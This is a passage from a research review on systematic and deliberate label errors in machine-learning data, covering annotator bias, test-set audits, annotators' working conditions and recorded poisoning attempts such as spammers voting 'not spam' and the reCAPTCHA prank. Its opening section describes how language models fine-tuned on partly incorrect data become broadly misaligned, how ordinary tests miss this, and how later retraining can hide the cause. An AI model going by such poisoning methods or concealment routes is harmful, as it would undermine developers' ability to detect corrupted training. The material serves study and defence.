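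*How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) reports damage from smaller amounts. When 10% of the fine-tuning data was incorrect, GPT-4o's technical performance and safety both dropped sharply. The paper puts the danger zone between 10% and 25% incorrect data. The model also got worse at the subject it had trained on, so a developer with correct test answers could have detected the problem without looking for misbehaviour elsewhere.

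The rates from different studies are hard to compare. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that they depend on which model judges the responses and where the researchers set the threshold, and that a model which has merely become less capable can look misaligned. It also found that models with the same rate on the standard questions could misbehave in different ways.

Ordinary tests could easily miss the effect. A developer who fine-tunes a model on car maintenance will test it on car maintenance, not on unrelated questions such as how to make money quickly. If the test set comes from the same source as the training data, it will count the model's repeated errors as correct. Even the 44 questions designed to reveal misalignment drew no misaligned responses when only 5% of the training answers were wrong, although the toxic persona feature was already clearly more active. The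 feature could therefore serve as an early warning, at least for a developer who can inspect the model's internals and already knows which feature to watch.

The broad misbehaviour is also easy to remove, which could help hide its cause. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues took a copy trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it again on fewer than 200 correct examples. Misaligned responses almost disappeared, whether the new examples were secure code or sound health advice. But the copy retrained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. So later training on good data from another subject can remove the most obvious sign of the problem while leaving more of the original error in place than training on the same subject would.

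## What audits of existing datasets show about annotators' beliefs and errors in test sets

In nearly all the experiments so far, researchers chose which labels to falsify. Auditors instead look for patterns in labels that people have already given to a dataset. They can show that systematic errors occur in ordinary work, but they often lack true labels for comparison and seldom know what the annotators were thinking.

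### One annotator's habits

Some annotators overuse a label. People in meetings often say "yeah", either to agree or only to show that they are listening, and an annotator can easily favour one reading. Reidsma and Carletta simulated what such a habit does to a classifier in *Reliability Measurement without Limits* (2008). They generated 3,000 items with known labels in five classes and altered some of the labels. They then trained a small neural network on 2,000 items and tested it on the rest, against both the altered and the true labels.

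In simulations, a network trained on randomly altered labels did better on the true labels than on the altered ones. When the simulated annotator overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too, and its measured accuracy could exceed its true accuracy. Researchers at the time commonly trusted data with a kappa of 0.8 and tolerated 0.67. How well these limits worked depended on how strongly the items' features predicted the true label. When the features predicted it very strongly, overuse inflated measured accuracy only if kappa fell below about 0.55. When they predicted it moderately, the inflation occurred at kappa values that researchers tolerated, and when they predicted it weakly, it occurred even above 0.8.

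In *Exploiting 'Subjective' Annotations*, Reidsma and op den Akker (2008) found a similar effect in real labels. Three annotators had sorted utterances from recorded meetings, all beginning with "yeah", into four types. The researchers trained a separate classifier on each annotator's labels and tested it on held-out labels from all three.

| Training labels from | Accuracy on A's test labels | Accuracy on B's test labels | Accuracy on C's test labels |
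|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator A | 69% | 64% | 52% |
| Annotator B | 59% | 68% | 48% |
| Annotator C | 63% | 57% | 66% |

The classifier trained on each annotator's labels did best on that annotator's test labels, by 4 to 14 percentage points. Annotator C labelled 22% of the training utterances "other", compared with about 9% for A and 11% for B, which looks like the overuse in the simulation. However, the three mostly labelled different utterances, so part of the gap may come from differences between the meetings rather than between the annotators.

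Project managers can easily miss such habits. In many language datasets, two people label a small part so the manager can measure agreement, and one person labels each remaining item. Beigman and Beigman Klebanov warn that differences in bias between annotators may hardly lower agreement in the small part but still do harm in the rest.

Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, studied three datasets of examples written by crowd workers, such as questions with one right and several wrong answers. Each dataset contained between 5,457 and 402,517 examples, written by 84 to 380 people. The team held out all the examples by five workers, trained the language model BERT on the others, and compared its accuracy on the held-out workers' examples with its accuracy on a random held-out set of the same size. They repeated this with five groups of workers per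 dataset.

In the smallest dataset, OpenBookQA, accuracy was lower for all five groups, by 12 to 23 points. In the other two, it fell for only about half the groups, by at most 10 points in one and 5 in the other. To test whether the unfamiliar workers had written harder questions, Geva and colleagues moved between 10% and 30% of a worker's examples into the training set. In two of the datasets, accuracy on that worker's remaining examples rose by 10 to 20 points, which would not have happened if the questions were inherently hard. The model had probably learned the workers' style of writing, and nothing suggests that their labels were wrong. The study is therefore good evidence that a test set written by the same workers as the training set can overstate a model's accuracy, but not that mislabelling is the cause.

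Geva and colleagues recommend using different annotators for the training and test sets, so that a model can't raise its test score by copying one annotator's habits. This precaution fails if most people in the annotator pool share a belief, because the test annotators will probably share it too.

### Dialect and attitudes in toxicity ratings

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, examined a real case much like the example of harmless comments in dialect. They studied two popular collections of 24,783 and 99,996 tweets, both labelled by crowd workers. An automatic tool estimated from each tweet's words how likely it was to be in African American English. The higher this estimate, the more often workers had labelled the tweet offensive (a correlation of 0.42 in the smaller collection) or abusive (0.35 in the larger).

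The team then trained a classifier on each collection. These are the results for the smaller one, measured against the workers' labels:

| Test tweets | Accuracy | Tweets not labelled offensive that the classifier called offensive |
|---|---|---|
| African American English | 94.3% | 46.3% |
| White-aligned English | 87.5% | 9.0% |
| All | 91.4% | 17.9% |

Judged by accuracy, the classifier seems to work best on African American English, yet it flagged nearly half of the tweets in that dialect that workers had not labelled offensive. Both results are possible only if workers had labelled at least 88% of the test tweets in that dialect offensive. The remaining tweets were so few that misclassifying nearly half of them lowered accuracy only slightly. The same-source test set did contain evidence of the fault, but a developer could find it only by separating the tweets by dialect and counting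 false alarms.

We don't know how many of the workers' labels were wrong, because the team had no independent true labels and assumed that tweets are, on average, equally toxic in each dialect. The smaller collection was also compiled by searching for terms from a hate-speech database, so it was not a random sample of either dialect. But on a separate collection of 56 million tweets, both classifiers were about twice as likely to label a tweet offensive or abusive if it was in African American English. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) found systematic racial bias in classifiers trained on each of five Twitter datasets.

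In the same 2019 study, Sap and colleagues tested whether annotators rate tweets differently when they consider the writer's dialect or race. Separate groups of workers rated 1,351 tweets, with five people in each group rating each tweet. Without any extra information, workers said in 42.5% of cases that a tweet in African American English could offend someone. This fell to 33.1% when the task stated the dialect, and to 30.1% when it asked workers to think about the writer's likely race.

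The drop of roughly a quarter suggests that many of the original labels came from misreading, because annotators who knowingly labelled against the evidence would have little reason to change their answers when they learned the dialect. The team cautions that some workers may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced.

A second study, *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021), measured annotators' beliefs directly. In it, 641 people in the United States rated the same 15 posts and then answered questions about their attitudes. One set of questions measured racist beliefs, such as denying that racial inequality exists. People who scored higher on this set rated the anti-Black posts as less racist (a correlation of −0.57), and the score accounts for about a third of the variation in people's average ratings. Those who thought that hate speech does serious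 harm gave higher ratings (0.53), and conservatives gave lower ones (−0.44). The annotators' own race mattered much less. Black participants rated the posts' offensiveness at 3.85 out of 5 on average, and white participants rated it at 3.59.

In a follow-up, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six people rating each post. Ratings were linked to racist beliefs and to concern about harm in the same direction as before, but less clearly. Conservatives and people with high scores for racist beliefs were also more likely to rate posts in African American English as toxic. The same annotators may therefore make opposite errors, excusing anti-Black posts and flagging harmless ones in dialect. PerspectiveAPI, a popular toxicity detector, gave anti-Black posts scores that were closer to the ratings of people with more racist beliefs.

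The study shows that the choice of annotators can shift the labels on one subject in a consistent direction, which a model can learn. These participants' sincere answers were not mislabels, however, because the task asked for their opinion. In *Identifying and Measuring Annotator Bias Based on Annotators' Demographic Characteristics*, Al Kuwatly, Wich and Groh (2020) compared classifiers trained on labels from different groups of people. They found bias connected with age, education and first language, but could not confirm any connected with gender.

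The evidence on political slant is weaker. In *Impact of Politically Biased Data on Hate Speech Classification*, Wich, Bauer and Groh (2020) simulated partisan annotators instead of using real ones. They combined 5,147 German tweets that annotators had labelled offensive with tweets from left-wing networks, right-wing networks or a neutral sample, and labelled all the added tweets non-offensive. They reasoned that tweets circulating within a network conform to its members' norms. They scored classifiers by F1, which combines the share of flagged tweets that are offensive with the share of offensive tweets that the classifier flags. Classifiers trained on the neutral dataset scored 84.8%, compared with 83.1% for the left-wing dataset and 78.7% for the right-wing one.

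These scores don't measure true accuracy, because the test tweets came from the same constructed datasets. Wich and colleagues also acknowledge that the offensive tweets may have included a lot of right-wing hate speech, which would make them harder to separate from the right-wing additions. One example shows the effect of slant more directly. An offensive tweet mocked "Gutmenschen", a German word for do-gooders that mostly right-wing speakers use as an insult. The neutral and left-wing classifiers gave it a 53% and 54% chance of being offensive, and the right-wing classifier gave it 9%.

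### Wrong labels in ten test sets

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for label errors in the test sets of ten widely cited datasets of images, text and sound. Where a dataset had no separate test set, they examined all of it.

The first step was to find suspicious labels with a classifier, using a method called confident learning. The method sets a threshold for each class, equal to the average probability the classifier gives that class on items labelled with it. If an image labelled "cheetah" has a tiger probability above the tiger threshold, it counts as a probable tiger. The method uses the number of such conflicts to estimate how many labels are wrong. It then flags that many items, starting with those whose recorded label is least probable relative to the most probable alternative.

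Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, checked the flagged items, or a random sample of them in the two largest datasets. Five workers saw each item with its recorded label and the classifier's suggested label, in random order, and could choose either, both or neither. Northcutt and colleagues counted an error if fewer than three of the five agreed with the recorded label. On average, this check confirmed 51% of the flagged labels as errors.

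| Dataset | Contents | Where the labels came from | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | Digits that writers had to copy | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs, 10 classes | People checking search results | 0.54% |
| CIFAR-100 | Photographs, 100 classes | People checking search results | 5.85% |
| Caltech-256 | Photographs, 256 classes | People checking search results | 1.54% |
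| ImageNet | Photographs, 1,000 classes | People checking search results | 5.83% |
| QuickDraw | Drawings from a game | Word that the player had to draw | 10.12% |
| 20 Newsgroups | Online posts | Group where the author posted | 1.09% |
| IMDB | Film reviews | Reviewer's own score | 2.90% |
| Amazon Reviews | Product reviews | Reviewer's own star rating | 3.90% |
| AudioSet | Sound clips | Majority of three annotators | 1.35% |

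The average error rate across the ten datasets is 3.3%, but annotators in the usual sense labelled only five of them. QuickDraw's 10% rate comes largely from players whose drawings did not resemble the word they had been given, so it is weak evidence of how often annotators err.

To check the method, experts reviewed 1,934 ImageNet pictures and spent about 13 times as long on each as the online workers had. They found a problem with 41% of the flagged labels and 16% of the unflagged ones. The method had left 89% of the pictures unflagged, so Northcutt and colleagues estimate that nearly 20% of all the labels have some problem. Most of the problem pictures in the unflagged group showed two classes at once. Only 3.2% of the unflagged pictures had a label clearly better than the one given, but across the whole set that would be about 1,400 pictures, roughly as many as the first search had found.

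The online workers also accepted the classifier's suggestion too readily. In one case the recorded label was "tick", the classifier suggested "scorpion", and the workers agreed, although the animal was a camel spider. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on annotation, describes the same tendency in projects where people check a machine's labels instead of producing their own, because a plausible suggestion makes them less likely to disagree.

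### Models that match the wrong labels

A majority of the workers agreed on a replacement label for 1,428 of the ImageNet errors. Northcutt and colleagues scored 34 existing networks on these pictures, first against the original wrong labels and then against the corrected ones. The ranking almost reversed near the top.

| Network | Matches the original wrong label | Matches the corrected label |
|---|---|---|
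| NASNet-large | 19.6% (1st of 34) | 66.3% (29th) |
| Xception | 17.7% (2nd) | 68.3% (24th) |
| ResNet-50, Keras version | 14.9% (9th) | 66.8% (28th) |
| ResNet-50, PyTorch version | 13.5% (20th) | 73.7% (2nd) |
| AlexNet | 11.1% (31st) | 59.0% (34th) |
| ResNet-18 | 6.5% (34th) | 82.4% (1st) |

NASNet-large matched the wrong label on mislabelled test pictures three times as often as the much smaller ResNet-18, which raised its score on the usual test. The networks could not have memorised the labels of test pictures, so they must have picked up some regularity that made the wrong labels predictable. But NASNet-large gave the corrected label for two thirds of the mislabelled pictures, so it had learned only a minority of the errors.

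Correcting the labels of 1,428 of ImageNet's 50,000 pictures had little practical effect. It narrowed NASNet-large's lead over ResNet-18 by less than one percentage point and hardly changed the overall ranking of the 34 networks. To simulate noisier datasets, Northcutt and colleagues removed correctly labelled pictures at random, which raised the share of mislabelled ones. When that share rose from 2.9% to 9%, ResNet-18 overtook ResNet-50 on the corrected labels. ResNet-50 still scored higher on the original labels, so a developer relying on those would have chosen it.

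The same reversal appeared among 13 networks on CIFAR-10, but only 18 pictures there had a corrected label. A single picture changes a network's score by 5.6 percentage points, so this result adds little evidence.

Northcutt and colleagues suggest two main explanations. Larger networks may be better at learning systematic errors from the training labels, which fits the experiments in which larger models learned false rules about small groups more readily. Or researchers may have designed recent networks by trial and error against this test set, keeping the changes that raised the score. The study does not distinguish between these explanations.

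Size alone can't explain the rankings. The two versions of ResNet-50 have the same design but ranked 2nd and 28th on the corrected labels. AlexNet and two versions of SqueezeNet were among the weakest networks on the original labels and were the three worst on the corrected ones. A ResNet-50 had proposed the corrections, which may have favoured networks that tend to give answers similar to its own.

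A more serious limitation for studying shared beliefs is that the search method flags a label only when it conflicts with the classifier's prediction, so it misses errors the classifier has learned. In the red-car dataset, the model gives every red car an 80% chance of being a van and a 20% chance of being a car. If it gives the correct class of every other vehicle a probability of 1, both thresholds are about 0.98. The method would flag a red car labelled "van" only if its car probability reached that threshold, but it is 0.2. The method would therefore flag none of the 400 wrong labels and estimate the dataset's error rate as zero.

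Confident learning also assumes that the chance of an error depends only on an item's true class, but this is not true of the red cars. The 3.3% figure is therefore a poor guide to how common belief-driven errors are. The audit is better evidence that models can gain from making the same errors as real test sets than of how many such errors exist.

### Disagreement as error or information

Some researchers object to treating disagreement between annotators as error. Munir and colleagues argue that disagreement often shows how people differ, and that a project loses this information when it reduces several labels to one. They cite research in which men's ratings of how safe a street feels did not reflect the risks that women experience. A majority vote among mostly male annotators would record such a street as safe and discard the women's answers as mistakes.

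They also report that poorly paid workers often give the answer they think the client wants because they fear losing pay if they disagree. When a task asks for workers' own opinions, this is deliberate mislabelling. High agreement may then indicate false labels, which a manager could be causing by penalising disagreement.

Reidsma and op den Akker distinguish between labelling what is directly observable and labelling what depends partly on the annotator's own ideas. If someone in a video raises a hand, an annotator who records the opposite is wrong. But two annotators with different ideas of dominance may disagree about whether someone is dominating a meeting without either making an error. For such subjective tasks, Reidsma and op den Akker propose training one classifier per annotator and giving an answer only when all the classifiers agree.

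On the "yeah" utterances, when this combination gave an answer, it was right more often than a single classifier trained on everyone's labels. For the category "other", 86% of its answers were correct, compared with 80% for the single classifier. But it gave no answer so often that it labelled only 43% of all utterances correctly, compared with 67% for the single classifier. The approach filters out individual habits, but if all the annotators share a false belief, their classifiers will give the same wrong answer.

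Much of this dispute can be settled by checking what each task asked. ImageNet's workers had to say whether a picture contained a certain object, even if it also contained others. Of the 2,916 labels that Northcutt and colleagues counted as errors, 597 were for pictures that showed both the recorded object and another one, so those labels were correct under the original instruction. For another 598, the five workers who rechecked each label reached no majority. In the remaining 1,721 pictures, or 3.4% of the set, most of the five agreed that the recorded label was wrong.

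The film reviews are a clearer case because the dataset defines a negative review as one whose author gave the film at most 4 points out of 10, while the workers who checked the labels judged only the text. These workers did not reach a majority on 552 of the 725 supposed errors. If a reviewer writes warmly about a film but gives it 3 points, the negative label does not match the tone of the text but is correct by the dataset's definition.

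Depending on the guideline, a toxicity label records either the annotator's own view or their application of a rule. When a label breaks a rule, showing that the annotator broke it knowingly also requires evidence that they understood it, and none of these audits collected any.

Keeping every annotator's label is useful even when the task has a right answer, because an auditor can then find the labels that a majority vote would have discarded and check them against the guideline.

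## What practitioners and annotators report about how errors pass and when they surface

An audit can find a wrong label years after an annotator recorded it, but it can't show why nobody caught it earlier. Developers and annotators can describe some of what happened in between.

### Failures that took years to appear

For *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (2021), Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues interviewed 53 people who built AI systems for fields such as health, farming, lending and wildlife protection. Twenty-three worked in India or on projects there, 16 in the United States and 14 in East and West Africa. The researchers use the term "data cascade" for a data problem that causes further trouble later in a project. Of the interviewees, 92% had experienced at least one, and 45% two or more.

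| Trigger | Share of interviewees | How teams noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Real conditions differ from the training data | 54.7% | System performance in use |
| Developers lack expertise in the field | 43.4% | System performance, or late talks with experts |
| Developers and data collectors have conflicting incentives | 32.1% | System performance, or damaged relations with partners |
| Organisations fail to document shared data | 20.8% | Manual review of single records, mostly by chance |

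Cascades of the first type took the longest to appear, up to two or three years, and almost always did so after release. Their usual causes included moved cameras, dirty lenses and changed regulations, so we can't use this figure to estimate how long a false label stays hidden.

Two other cases are closer to mislabelling. A developer in India said that insurers' past decisions on claims, which served as labels, were wrong 10–15% of the time, and that nobody could correct them. Another team in India built a model to predict where poachers would strike. After its release, patrollers disputed the predictions, and the team learned that its data lacked most of the attacks. The model had presumably learned to treat many dangerous places as safe.

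Sambasivan and colleagues attribute part of the delay in finding errors to what teams measure. Developers had no direct measure of data quality, so they relied on accuracy and similar scores, which show how well a model fits its data but not whether the data are right. They also had little incentive to check the data more closely, because work on models led to publications and jobs while careful data work went largely unrewarded.

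### Red cars in the car industry

Carmakers buy much of the software that recognises vehicles and pedestrians from chains of suppliers, some of which specialise in annotation. For *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development*, Hina Saeeda's team held 19 interviews with 20 experts from six companies and four research institutes in Europe and the UK. The team sorted the problems the experts described into 18 types.

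| Group | Types of error |
|---|---|
| Completeness | Missing attributes; missing feedback loop; privacy omissions; missing rare cases; selection bias; unsynchronised sensors |
| Accuracy | Wrong class; inaccurate outlines; wrong level of detail; insufficient guidance; bias-driven errors |
| Consistency | Disagreement between annotators; ambiguous instructions; ignorance of the data's purpose; poor hand-offs; too little review and logging; lack of standards; mismatches between sensors |

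Several of these, such as insufficient guidance, are causes of wrong labels rather than kinds of wrong label. None of the types is defined by intent.

In its discussion of bias-driven errors, the paper quotes a perception expert with ten years' experience who worked for an annotation supplier. The expert described systematic mislabelling in subsets of the data, gave red cars as an example, and added that supervisors "might have interpreted differently". The invented example of the red cars therefore has a counterpart in practice, but we don't know from the published remark what the annotators called the cars, how many they mislabelled, how anyone found out, or whether anyone chose the wrong label knowingly.

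The mention of supervisors suggests a disagreement about the rule. In *RE for AI in Practice* (2025), a companion paper on annotation requirements, Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues report that a quality expert at the same supplier described supervisors who change an annotator's label because they interpret it differently. The wrong labels on red cars could therefore have come from the annotators or from supervisors who overrode them.

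The quality expert considered the missing feedback loop the most striking gap in the process, because teams could not adjust their approach while annotating and so repeated their mistakes. Interviewees raised this and selection bias more often than any other completeness problem. An annotator who misreads a rule in the first batch and is never told will probably misread it the same way in the last, so a single misunderstanding becomes a systematic error.

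Saeeda's team later asked four practitioners to assess the list. One of them, from an annotation supplier, warned that systematic errors lead models to learn incorrect patterns. The warning agrees with theory and with the experiments on classifiers, but it is an expert's opinion that the paper doesn't support with measurements.

### From the annotator to the road

None of these interviewees followed a single false label from start to finish. But we can join their accounts of separate stages by imagining the 10,000 images from the earlier example, with 400 red cars labelled as vans, passing through a supply chain like theirs.

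Before delivery, reviewers at the annotation company compare the labels with their own reading of the guideline. *Making Data Work Count* (2023), an ethnographic study of annotation centres, describes senior annotators who do the quality checks and managers who had often started as annotators. Nobody reported the next step, but people who learned the work in the same place may well share a mistaken rule about red cars and so pass the labels. Reviewers can also change the work. In *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (2025), outside annotators were paid per conversation they wrote, and in-house annotators reviewed the conversations. An automatic check had raised comments on 60% of those the reviewers accepted, which the researchers take as a sign that reviewers edited many of them to make them acceptable. Correction takes the least work at this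 stage, because the company only has to relabel the affected images.

The buyer then has to decide whether to accept the delivery. Heyn, Habibullah and colleagues (2023), in *Automotive Perception Software Development*, interviewed 19 practitioners from five companies, who said there was no clear way to measure annotation quality. One said that buyers have to judge the labels from the supplier's description of its process. The interviewees worried less about imprecise outlines than about inconsistency among hundreds of annotators, who read a specification differently and put the same type of object in different classes. Annotators who share a false belief produce fewer such inconsistencies, so a buyer who looks for them will tend to be reassured.

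Inspecting a sample may not help either. A research engineer told Saeeda's team that annotation companies aimed for 95% accuracy and relied on manual review to check it. Suppose the buyer accepts a delivery if at least 95% of the sampled labels are correct. A perfect checker who inspects 500 of the 10,000 images will find about 20 wrong labels, or 4%, and will accept the delivery about nine times out of ten. If the checker inspects 1,000 images, the chance of acceptance rises to about 96%, because a larger sample gives a more precise estimate of the error rate, which is within the limit. A checker who only counts errors would not notice that they are all on red cars. A checker who shared the annotators' belief would object to only about five labels in 500, and all of those labels would be correct.

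This calculation is hypothetical, but practitioners have reported pressure on inspection. The supplier's quality expert told Saeeda and colleagues that manual checks had fallen from 10% to 5% of the data. A data scientist at another company estimated that fixing errors caused by tight budgets cost three times as much as labelling properly in the first place.

Training then reinforces the error, because it compares the model's outputs only with the recorded labels. The evidence for this step comes from theory and experiments, not from the interviews. After training, the developer has to retrain the model as well as relabel the data.

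In validation, the developer compares the model's answers with held-out labels, and the error passes if the annotators who labelled the training data also produced those labels. The interviews show that developers rely on such scores, but they include no case in which a score concealed a deliberate error. Harvey and colleagues asked their interviewees whether wrong labels are acceptable if the model still predicts well. A developer cannot reliably tell whether it does when the test labels come from the same annotators. By this stage, mistakes can be hard to sort out. One engineer told Saeeda and colleagues that saving days on annotation had led to months of debugging.

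When the carmaker integrates the software into a vehicle, it checks the system's behaviour against requirements that can be very general. One of Heyn and colleagues' interviewees described customers who simply asked for a system that never misses a pedestrian. A system that mistakes red cars for vans could meet that requirement. Suppliers also treat their development details as intellectual property, so the carmaker may see them only at occasional joint reviews. Vehicle tests do catch some annotation faults. A researcher told Saeeda and colleagues that missing features in 3D annotations had caused autonomous vehicles to misjudge where they could drive during tests. But the head of research at another supplier said that the team could not trace which version of the annotations had caused which problem.

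Once the system is in use, people can compare its output with what they see in the world. How soon they notice an error depends on its consequences. Drivers of red cars would complain quickly if they received toll bills for vans, but they would have little reason to notice that a braking system had put the car ahead in the wrong class. If users share the annotators' belief, they may never object. These are inferences, but Sambasivan and colleagues document cases in which late discovery forced teams to collect data again, improve labels or abandon projects. Some failures harmed the people the systems were supposed to help.

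### Pay, pressure and reasons to depart from instructions

Annotators' own accounts are mostly about their working conditions. The most detailed recent study of data workers in the United States is *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by AWU-CWA, a union of Alphabet workers, and TechEquity, an advocacy group. Between April and July 2025, the two groups surveyed 160 workers and interviewed 15 of them. None of the workers they quote describes knowingly recording a false label.

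The median wage was $15 an hour, and 86% of respondents worried about meeting their financial responsibilities. *Data Work in Egypt* (Raymond, Neveux and colleagues, 2025) found that 83% of workers on annotation platforms did the work mainly because they needed the money. They earned an average of $59 a month for about 12 hours a week. Joan Kinyua, who represents data labellers in Kenya, told the AI Now Institute for *Reframing Impact* (2026) that people who went unpaid after a full month's work had nobody to report it to. *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South* (Brookings) cites a 2025 survey of 76 workers in Colombia, Ghana and Kenya, some of whom described forced unpaid overtime and withheld payments. People who badly need the income may be less willing to dispute an instruction they think is wrong, though low pay gives them no reason to prefer one particular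 false label.

Time limits have a more direct effect on labels. In the American survey, 69% of respondents had an estimated time for each task, and more than half of those thought it was often too short to do the task accurately. One worker described having five minutes to check whether a YouTube video that might last three hours broke the rules. Anyone who took longer was paid for only five minutes. A rater who approves such a video after watching a fraction of it knows the label has little basis but does not know whether it is false.

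Another rater, who worked on Google's models, said managers told raters to look up unfamiliar facts by asking Gemini, Google's own AI model, instead of doing independent research. Raters who do this will tend to repeat Gemini's mistakes, so their errors could be systematic even if no rater intends them.

Many workers also feel watched without knowing what their employer wants. Half of the American respondents found the requirements for staying in good standing somewhat unclear, and another 36% found them very unclear. Nearly a third had been suspended, usually without pay. In *Data Labelers Association speaks up for invisible workers*, a Kenyan worker told WageIndicator that he did not know whether the company stored images from his working hours or what happened to them.

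Such conditions can reward workers for giving the answer the reviewer expects. A former worker for the platform Outlier with expertise in business said that a reviewer without that expertise had marked down their response. Managers tended to advise workers to raise their average by completing more tasks instead of appealing. A worker in this position might start recording the reviewer's answer against their own judgement, but this one did not report doing so.

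Annotators often don't know what their labels are for. One of the American workers had labelled satellite images and wondered who used them, and a machine-learning expert told Saeeda's team that annotators thought they could do better work if they knew the purpose. Sabotaging a particular product is harder without this information, but an annotator who mislabels because of a belief about what the images show doesn't need it.

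Some workers have reasons to want a system to fail. In the American survey, 52% thought they were training AI to replace other people's jobs, and 36% thought they were training it to replace their own. One worker objected to uses in war and policing. But these studies document only open responses. An Egyptian worker refused tasks that conflicted with their morals. SOMO, a Dutch organisation that researches multinational companies, describes a strike in January 2026 at Covalen, a company in Dublin that does AI training work for Meta. Open protest can be risky, and another Egyptian worker recalled a ban after people complained together about falling rates. This might make secret protest through false labels more attractive, but none of these workers reported it.

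The closest evidence that workers knowingly falsify data comes from the people who commission the work. Sambasivan and colleagues heard of a few cases in which field workers fabricated data because they were not paid for collecting it or were paid per task. *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026), a study of opinion on Reddit, found prolific online workers who labelled posts without reading them, either at random or by a fixed strategy. These workers had passed a filter that required an approval rate of at least 98%. The study explains that many clients approve bad work because they fear retaliation on sites where workers review clients.

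*Brexit Means Brexit* calls these workers malicious, but they seem to have wanted quick money rather than a faulty model. The team that made the dataset for *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) similarly called annotators "adversarial" if they pasted in explanations or seemed to have used AI to write them. It removed more than 350 people who failed its checks. Neither study shows that anyone was trying to teach a model a wrong pattern.

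### What self-reports leave out

Practitioners can only describe failures they have noticed. If annotators, testers and users all accept the same false label, nobody will report the error in an interview. The 92% in Sambasivan and colleagues' study therefore doesn't measure how many errors stayed hidden. It also isn't a rate of labelling errors, because most of the triggers involved other problems.

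People also tend to explain failures according to their own role. Several developers blamed data collectors' lack of interest or training, while an American fact checker guessed that 75% of poor work was due to poor instructions. Both may be right about their own projects. But Saeeda's team interviewed engineers, researchers and quality experts, not rank-and-file annotators, so its evidence about annotators' reasons is largely second-hand. The team also cut its list of codes for problems in the transcripts from 64 to 18 by dropping those that came up three times or fewer. If one or two experts had mentioned sabotage, this step could have removed it from the main list.

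The American survey reached workers through social media and workers' networks, so it may have attracted people with grievances. Even so, an annotator who had sabotaged a dataset would have good reason not to admit it, because they could lose their job. Belief-driven mislabelling is also hard to find in surveys, because annotators who are sure that red cars count as vans could truthfully answer that they have never recorded a label they thought was wrong.

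## Recorded cases of deliberate false labelling

People who falsify labels have good reason not to tell an interviewer, but some cases have become public in other ways. Only one of these involves a paid rater. In most, users of a service or a rival company supplied the false labels through clicks or verdicts that a system treated as labels.

### Spammers who vote on their own messages

Email providers use their customers as unpaid annotators. When someone marks a message as "spam" or "not spam", the provider can use that as a label to train its filter. Spammers can open email accounts, or break into other people's, and mark their own messages as "not spam".

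Bursztein (2018), who worked on Google's defences against abuse, writes in *Attacks against machine learning* that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly tried to mislead the Gmail filter by reporting huge amounts of spam as "not spam". Google saw at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. The mislabelling was clearly malicious, since the groups knew the messages were spam and wanted the filter to let them through.

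Bursztein's account is good evidence that the attempts took place, because it comes from the company that received the reports. It is much weaker evidence of their effect. He does not say how many false reports or accounts were involved, or whether more spam reached people's inboxes. Gmail also combined several classifiers with other signals, such as the sender's reputation, so the false reports could have skewed one classifier without changing many final decisions.

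For *Spam or ham?* (2011), Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues studied four months of votes at a large web mail provider. Spammers were using bots to control compromised accounts and vote "not spam" on incoming spam, which let the computers sending it operate for longer. Existing detection methods could not find these accounts, so the team developed a clustering method that identified 1.1 million potentially compromised ones.

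The team puts the method's false positive rate at 0.17%. If this means the share of honest accounts wrongly flagged, the method would wrongly flag 170,000 accounts at a provider with 100 million honest ones. The 1.1 million figure is therefore best treated as a rough estimate of the number of false voters. It still suggests that false votes were common at this provider several years before the attempts on Gmail.

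Unlike most annotators, spammers can choose which items they label. Suppose a spam campaign reaches 100,000 people and 2,000 of them report it. The spammer also sends it to 3,000 accounts they control, all of which vote "not spam". Then 60% of the votes on that campaign are false, even if they are a tiny fraction of all the votes the provider receives that day. As with the red cars, the error rate within the group matters more than the overall rate. A filter tested against the same votes would be marked correct for letting the campaign through.

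False feedback can also make something good look bad. Bursztein describes how a group on the message board 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app in 2017 to lower its ranking in the Google and Apple app stores. Bursztein does not say whether any model learned from these ratings.

### A false word for scanned books

In April 2009, *Time* magazine ran an online poll to choose the world's most influential person. Members of the loose internet group Anonymous wrote programs that cast thousands of votes a minute, ranking the candidates so that the first letters of their names spelled out a message. *Time* responded by adding reCAPTCHA, a test that people can pass and programs generally can't.

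Each reCAPTCHA challenge showed two words. One was a control word with a known answer, which the system used to check that the user was human. The other came from a scanned text that character-recognition programs had failed to read reliably, and the user's answer became a label for it. When people consistently gave the same answer for an unknown word, reCAPTCHA could use that word as a control in later challenges.

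Music Machinery's *moot wins, Time Inc. loses*, a blog post based on contact with the group, explains how its members tried to exploit this. They typed the control word correctly and entered "penis" for the unknown one. They hoped that if they did this often enough, "penis" would become the accepted answer for a large share of the control words, and their voting programs could get through by entering it every time. They were amused that the word might also turn up in digitised books for years to come, but their main aim was to win the poll.

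Luis von Ahn, who led the reCAPTCHA project, told the blog why the plan could not work. The service handled over 400 million challenges a week, while the group submitted about 200,000. reCAPTCHA showed each unknown word to several users chosen at random and counted their answers only if they got the control word right. The group would have needed at least 100 times as many entries to make any progress, and the service had other protections.

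We can check this reasoning with a simplified model. Suppose reCAPTCHA shows each unknown word to three random users and accepts the majority's answer, and the group makes all its entries in a single week. With 400 million challenges that week, reCAPTCHA would label about 133 million words. A word gets the false label only if at least two of the three users who see it belong to the group.

| False entries in the week | Share of all entries | Words given the false label |
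|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 0.05% | About 100 |
| 2 million | 0.5% | About 10,000 |
| 20 million | 5% | About 970,000 |

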